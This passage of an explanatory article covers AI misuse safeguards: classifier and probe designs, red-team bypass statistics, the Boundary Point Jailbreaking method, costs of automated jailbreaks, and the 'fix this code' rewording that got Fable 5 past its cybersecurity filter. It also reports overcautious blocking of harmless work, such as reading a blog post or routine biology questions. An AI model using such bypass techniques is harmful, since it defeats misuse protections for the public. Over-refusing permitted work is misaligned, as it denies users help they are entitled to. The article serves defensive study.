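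Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt, then checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it. The customer's instruction and an answer about ham look suspicious together, even if neither does alone.

These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. The researchers tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under the other. A novice can't tell which answers are wrong, so the lost accuracy is an obstacle. But the gap between the two disguises suggests a better one might reduce accuracy less.

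### A cheap check before an expensive one

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small one checks everything and sends about 10% of exchanges to the large one, which makes the decision. The system can tolerate many false positives from the small classifier, because each one only leads to a second check. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the computation needed by a factor of 5.4.

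They then found a first stage that needed even less computation. As a language model reads and writes, it calculates thousands of internal numbers for each token, called activations. A linear probe adds these up with learned weights, as Fomin's classifiers did. Because the model has already calculated the activations, the probe adds very little work. For an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

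Training the probe was less simple, because each example had only one label for the whole exchange. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless sentence and then diverge, one towards a weapon and the other towards homework. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score that shared beginning as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers instead gave each position t a weight that depends on the probe's own score z at that point:

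weight at t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

If the scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. The probe is therefore penalized very little for giving the harmless beginning a low score, but heavily for a single confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. The researchers also averaged scores over 16 tokens in training so that one odd word couldn't set off an alarm by itself.

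On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as the larger separate classifier. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The less a filter's mistakes overlap with those of the existing filters, the more protection it adds. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks.

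In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

### How much the new version improved

The table gives Anthropic's own results. A serious bypass is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

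| System | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Computing cost, oldest system = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious bypass took 30 hours to find, and no attacker got answers to all eight questions.

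The reduction in cost is large and convincing. The improvement in robustness is less certain because there were so few bypasses. If the final system had been only as strong as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 serious bypasses, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they weren't. The drop in refusals also looks bigger in the paper's summary than in its table. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

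According to a footnote, no participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but expert attackers working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This finding is perhaps the best guide to all these results, because a bounty measures only what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend.

Even so, this is a much better record than the guard models had in independent tests. A refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, and dozens of hours of skilled work is a lot of effort for an attacker.

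### What it costs to break a model

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, which had already found a jailbreak for every system it tested, developed a stronger method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Attackers have long had difficulty with filters that only block or pass messages, because they can't tell how close a blocked message came to passing. The new method lets them estimate this. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the attacker adds random distortions to forbidden prompts until some versions pass and others don't, and uses the share that passes as a score. The attacker then looks for added text that raises the score, and gradually removes the distortions.

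WAF-A-MoLE needed a filter that showed its score, but this method gives an attacker a score even when the developer doesn't provide one.

In April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's own report, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said only that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak on such tasks. Both accounts can be true if the jailbreak worked for only some kinds of forbidden request, but outsiders can't check this.

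FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a program that recombined those parts automatically. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The estimate assumes the attacker has the same program.

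| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks, $58 for every subject tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably above $14,000 |

This is some of the strongest evidence that safeguards work, because all four models faced the same attacks under the same conditions. It doesn't show how much the filters contributed, since FAR.AI tested whole systems, including the models' trained refusals. FAR.AI also isn't completely independent, because it does testing for developers, and Cunningham and colleagues thank it for attacking versions of their classifiers.

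The $14,000 is the price of one attack method used without much skill. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and for some models an expert's help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by ten. The AI Security Institute needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol, the same month that FAR.AI found none. Both results can be true if Sol resists recombined public tricks but not specialists with better methods. Most would-be attackers are not specialists, but they can choose which model to attack. While Grok 4.5 costs $24 to break, the stronger defenses of other models mainly protect against misuse of capabilities that Grok 4.5 lacks.

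### Fable 5 and its safety margin

That exception was the reason for the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only selected organisations could use. Anthropic said the model was better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, and could help with dangerous biology.

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

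The classifiers had a deliberately wide safety margin, so they blocked any request that did not look clearly safe. Some jailbreaks work only on requests that the classifiers would narrowly have blocked, and with a wide margin those requests were probably harmless anyway.

Anthropic said that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the intervention rate was far above the 0.05% of queries that the January system refused, even allowing for the difference between a query and a session. It was higher because the January system covered only a few weapons subjects. Security researchers complained at once. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti of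 IBM, who said that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", and another researcher found that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

A visible block helps honest users, but it also shows attackers whether each attempt passed, which they need to know to probe a safeguard. Anthropic at first hid one of its safeguards, which covered work on building advanced language models. Visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", the company said in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, while hidden ones could be narrower. After criticism, it called hiding the safeguard the wrong tradeoff and made it visible. It now also charges for some refused requests "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. This makes it more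 expensive to run an attack that learns from thousands of refusals, but honest users may also pay for requests refused by mistake. The charge doesn't apply to cybersecurity requests, for which false positives are more common.

Anthropic also has Claude assess each conversation straight after responding and give it a priority for human review, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These are company figures, and they can't include misuse that both systems missed. The false positive rate would be high for a system that blocks, but it is more tolerable in one that helps reviewers decide what to read first. An attacker who has persuaded the model to help might also be able to persuade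 it to give a favourable assessment.

### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

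The order came after Amazon researchers found and reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. CNAS, which gives the government's side second-hand, says officials heard that people at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The officials regarded the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". The Commerce Department acted when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. At the time, Anthropic described a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had received only verbal evidence.

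The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### "Fix this code"

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped create the US Defense Department's first bug bounty, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source programs with known flaws and new programs with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when asked to "review the code for security issues", but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

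Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass. Programmers who defend software find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and a model that can't help with this is much less useful to them. Moussouris thought nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing code, and that other models, including foreign ones not subject to American export controls, would soon have the same abilities.

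Anthropic gave a slightly different reading in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It accepted that the technique had got past a safeguard, but only into the safety margin. When it repeated the work with other models, it found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

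These readings conflict less than they seem to. A safeguard failed in the plain sense that Fable 5 refused one request and then complied with another that gave much the same result. Whether that was dangerous depends on how much the result added to an attacker's abilities, and on this the evidence favours Anthropic and Moussouris. That evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic was testing its own product while the government kept it off the market. The code also contained known or planted flaws that weaker models could find, so the experiment doesn't seem able to show whether "fix this code" would get Fable 5 to reveal a flaw that only Fable 5 could find, which is the case worth worrying about.

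### Requests that don't reveal intent

Suppose the pizzeria's filter blocks the question "Which of these pizzas have pineapple on them?" A customer can instead send the menu with the instruction "Please take off all the pineapple" and compare the new menu with the old one to see which pizzas had pineapple. The owner has little reason to object to this instruction, but following it always reveals the answer to the blocked question.

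Repairing code works the same way, because a repair shows where the flaw was. Attackers sometimes build attacks by studying security updates, and a published defence can also help them, as Amazon's publication of its React2Shell rules showed.

Requests like this are called dual-use, and no classifier can learn to pick out the harmful ones from the text alone, because the text doesn't reveal the sender's intent. Suppose 1,000 people send the same program with the words "fix this code", and five of them want to attack somebody else's copy. A filter that has only the text can pass all 1,000 requests or block them all. Blocking at random would, on average, stop the same proportion of both groups. Obfuscation is different because the hidden content is in the message, and a filter can recover it by decoding.

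Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. It says that in the difficult ones, whether a use is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission.

| Class | Example | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
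| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing known flaws | Allow, with some false positives |

The Amazon technique fell somewhere between the last two rows. To separate the second row from the third, a classifier would have to determine whether other models could find a particular flaw, and the request doesn't contain that information.

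### The repair

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. It reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model might produce information too vague to help an attacker. It also said the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, a drawback of the kind Moussouris had predicted.

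The 99% figure covers the specific technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gave no such figure for people who change the wording in response. Fable 5's blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. For these flaws, the new classifier may have changed little except which model answers. It could matter more for a flaw that Opus 4.8 can't find.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Another part of the department had restricted the model because the old safeguards failed.

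### Grading a jailbreak

Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic was soon working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and published an early draft for cybersecurity in July. Anthropic proposed to score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- For how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
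- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The total gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the score seems to understate the risk, but they can't lower it. If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other answers are.

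Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell. If somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find the flaw, the jailbreak would have scored highly, because no other tool could find the flaw then. The same output would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is sensible, since blocking what anyone can look up achieves nothing, but it makes the score depend on other companies' products. If Grok 4.5 will help with a task for $24, a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to do the same task is worth little to an attacker and scores low. Every poorly protected model therefore makes jailbreaks of competing models seem less serious. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would presumably be CJS-0, but someone other than the developer should do the grading.

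CNAS had proposed a rival scale on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also covers how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the results are and how easily it can spread. It adds a measure of depth, which is whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Depth matters for cyberattacks because they usually take many steps. CNAS wanted government agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match their response to the risk. Such a process could have shown within days that weaker models found the same flaws.

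### Narrowing the margin

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic began to reduce the false positives. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, which it considered better than delaying the launch by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

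Staff used the same method as in January 2025. Advised by internal and external experts, they rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology homework. The company said the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions, but gave no rate.

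The 85% cut in false positives is impressive, but the original filter blocked nearly everything in the subject. The easiest false positives to remove are questions that no weapon-maker needs to ask. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed largely blocked because the same work in those fields can serve both legitimate research and weapon-making. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash, and either a drug company or a poisoner could ask for help isolating them.

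Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic said some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also repeated an 85% reduction for medicine and biology, probably the August cut. Axios reported that the interventions had been a major complaint among developers, and one company founder said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them.

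Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, changed less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and fewer on Mythos. On its help page, Anthropic lists the same blocked subjects for all three versions of Fable and still tells users to expect high fallback rates for routine cybersecurity tasks. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

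The larger change was in who could avoid the filter. Anthropic had recently expanded its programmes for checking the identity and purpose of organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Once checked, these organisations can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic is also working on safeguards for its Opus models that vary with how much it trusts an account. Account trust resembles the sender reputation that email providers use. It supplies some of the information that a dual-use request lacks, but it also gives attackers a reason to steal trusted accounts.
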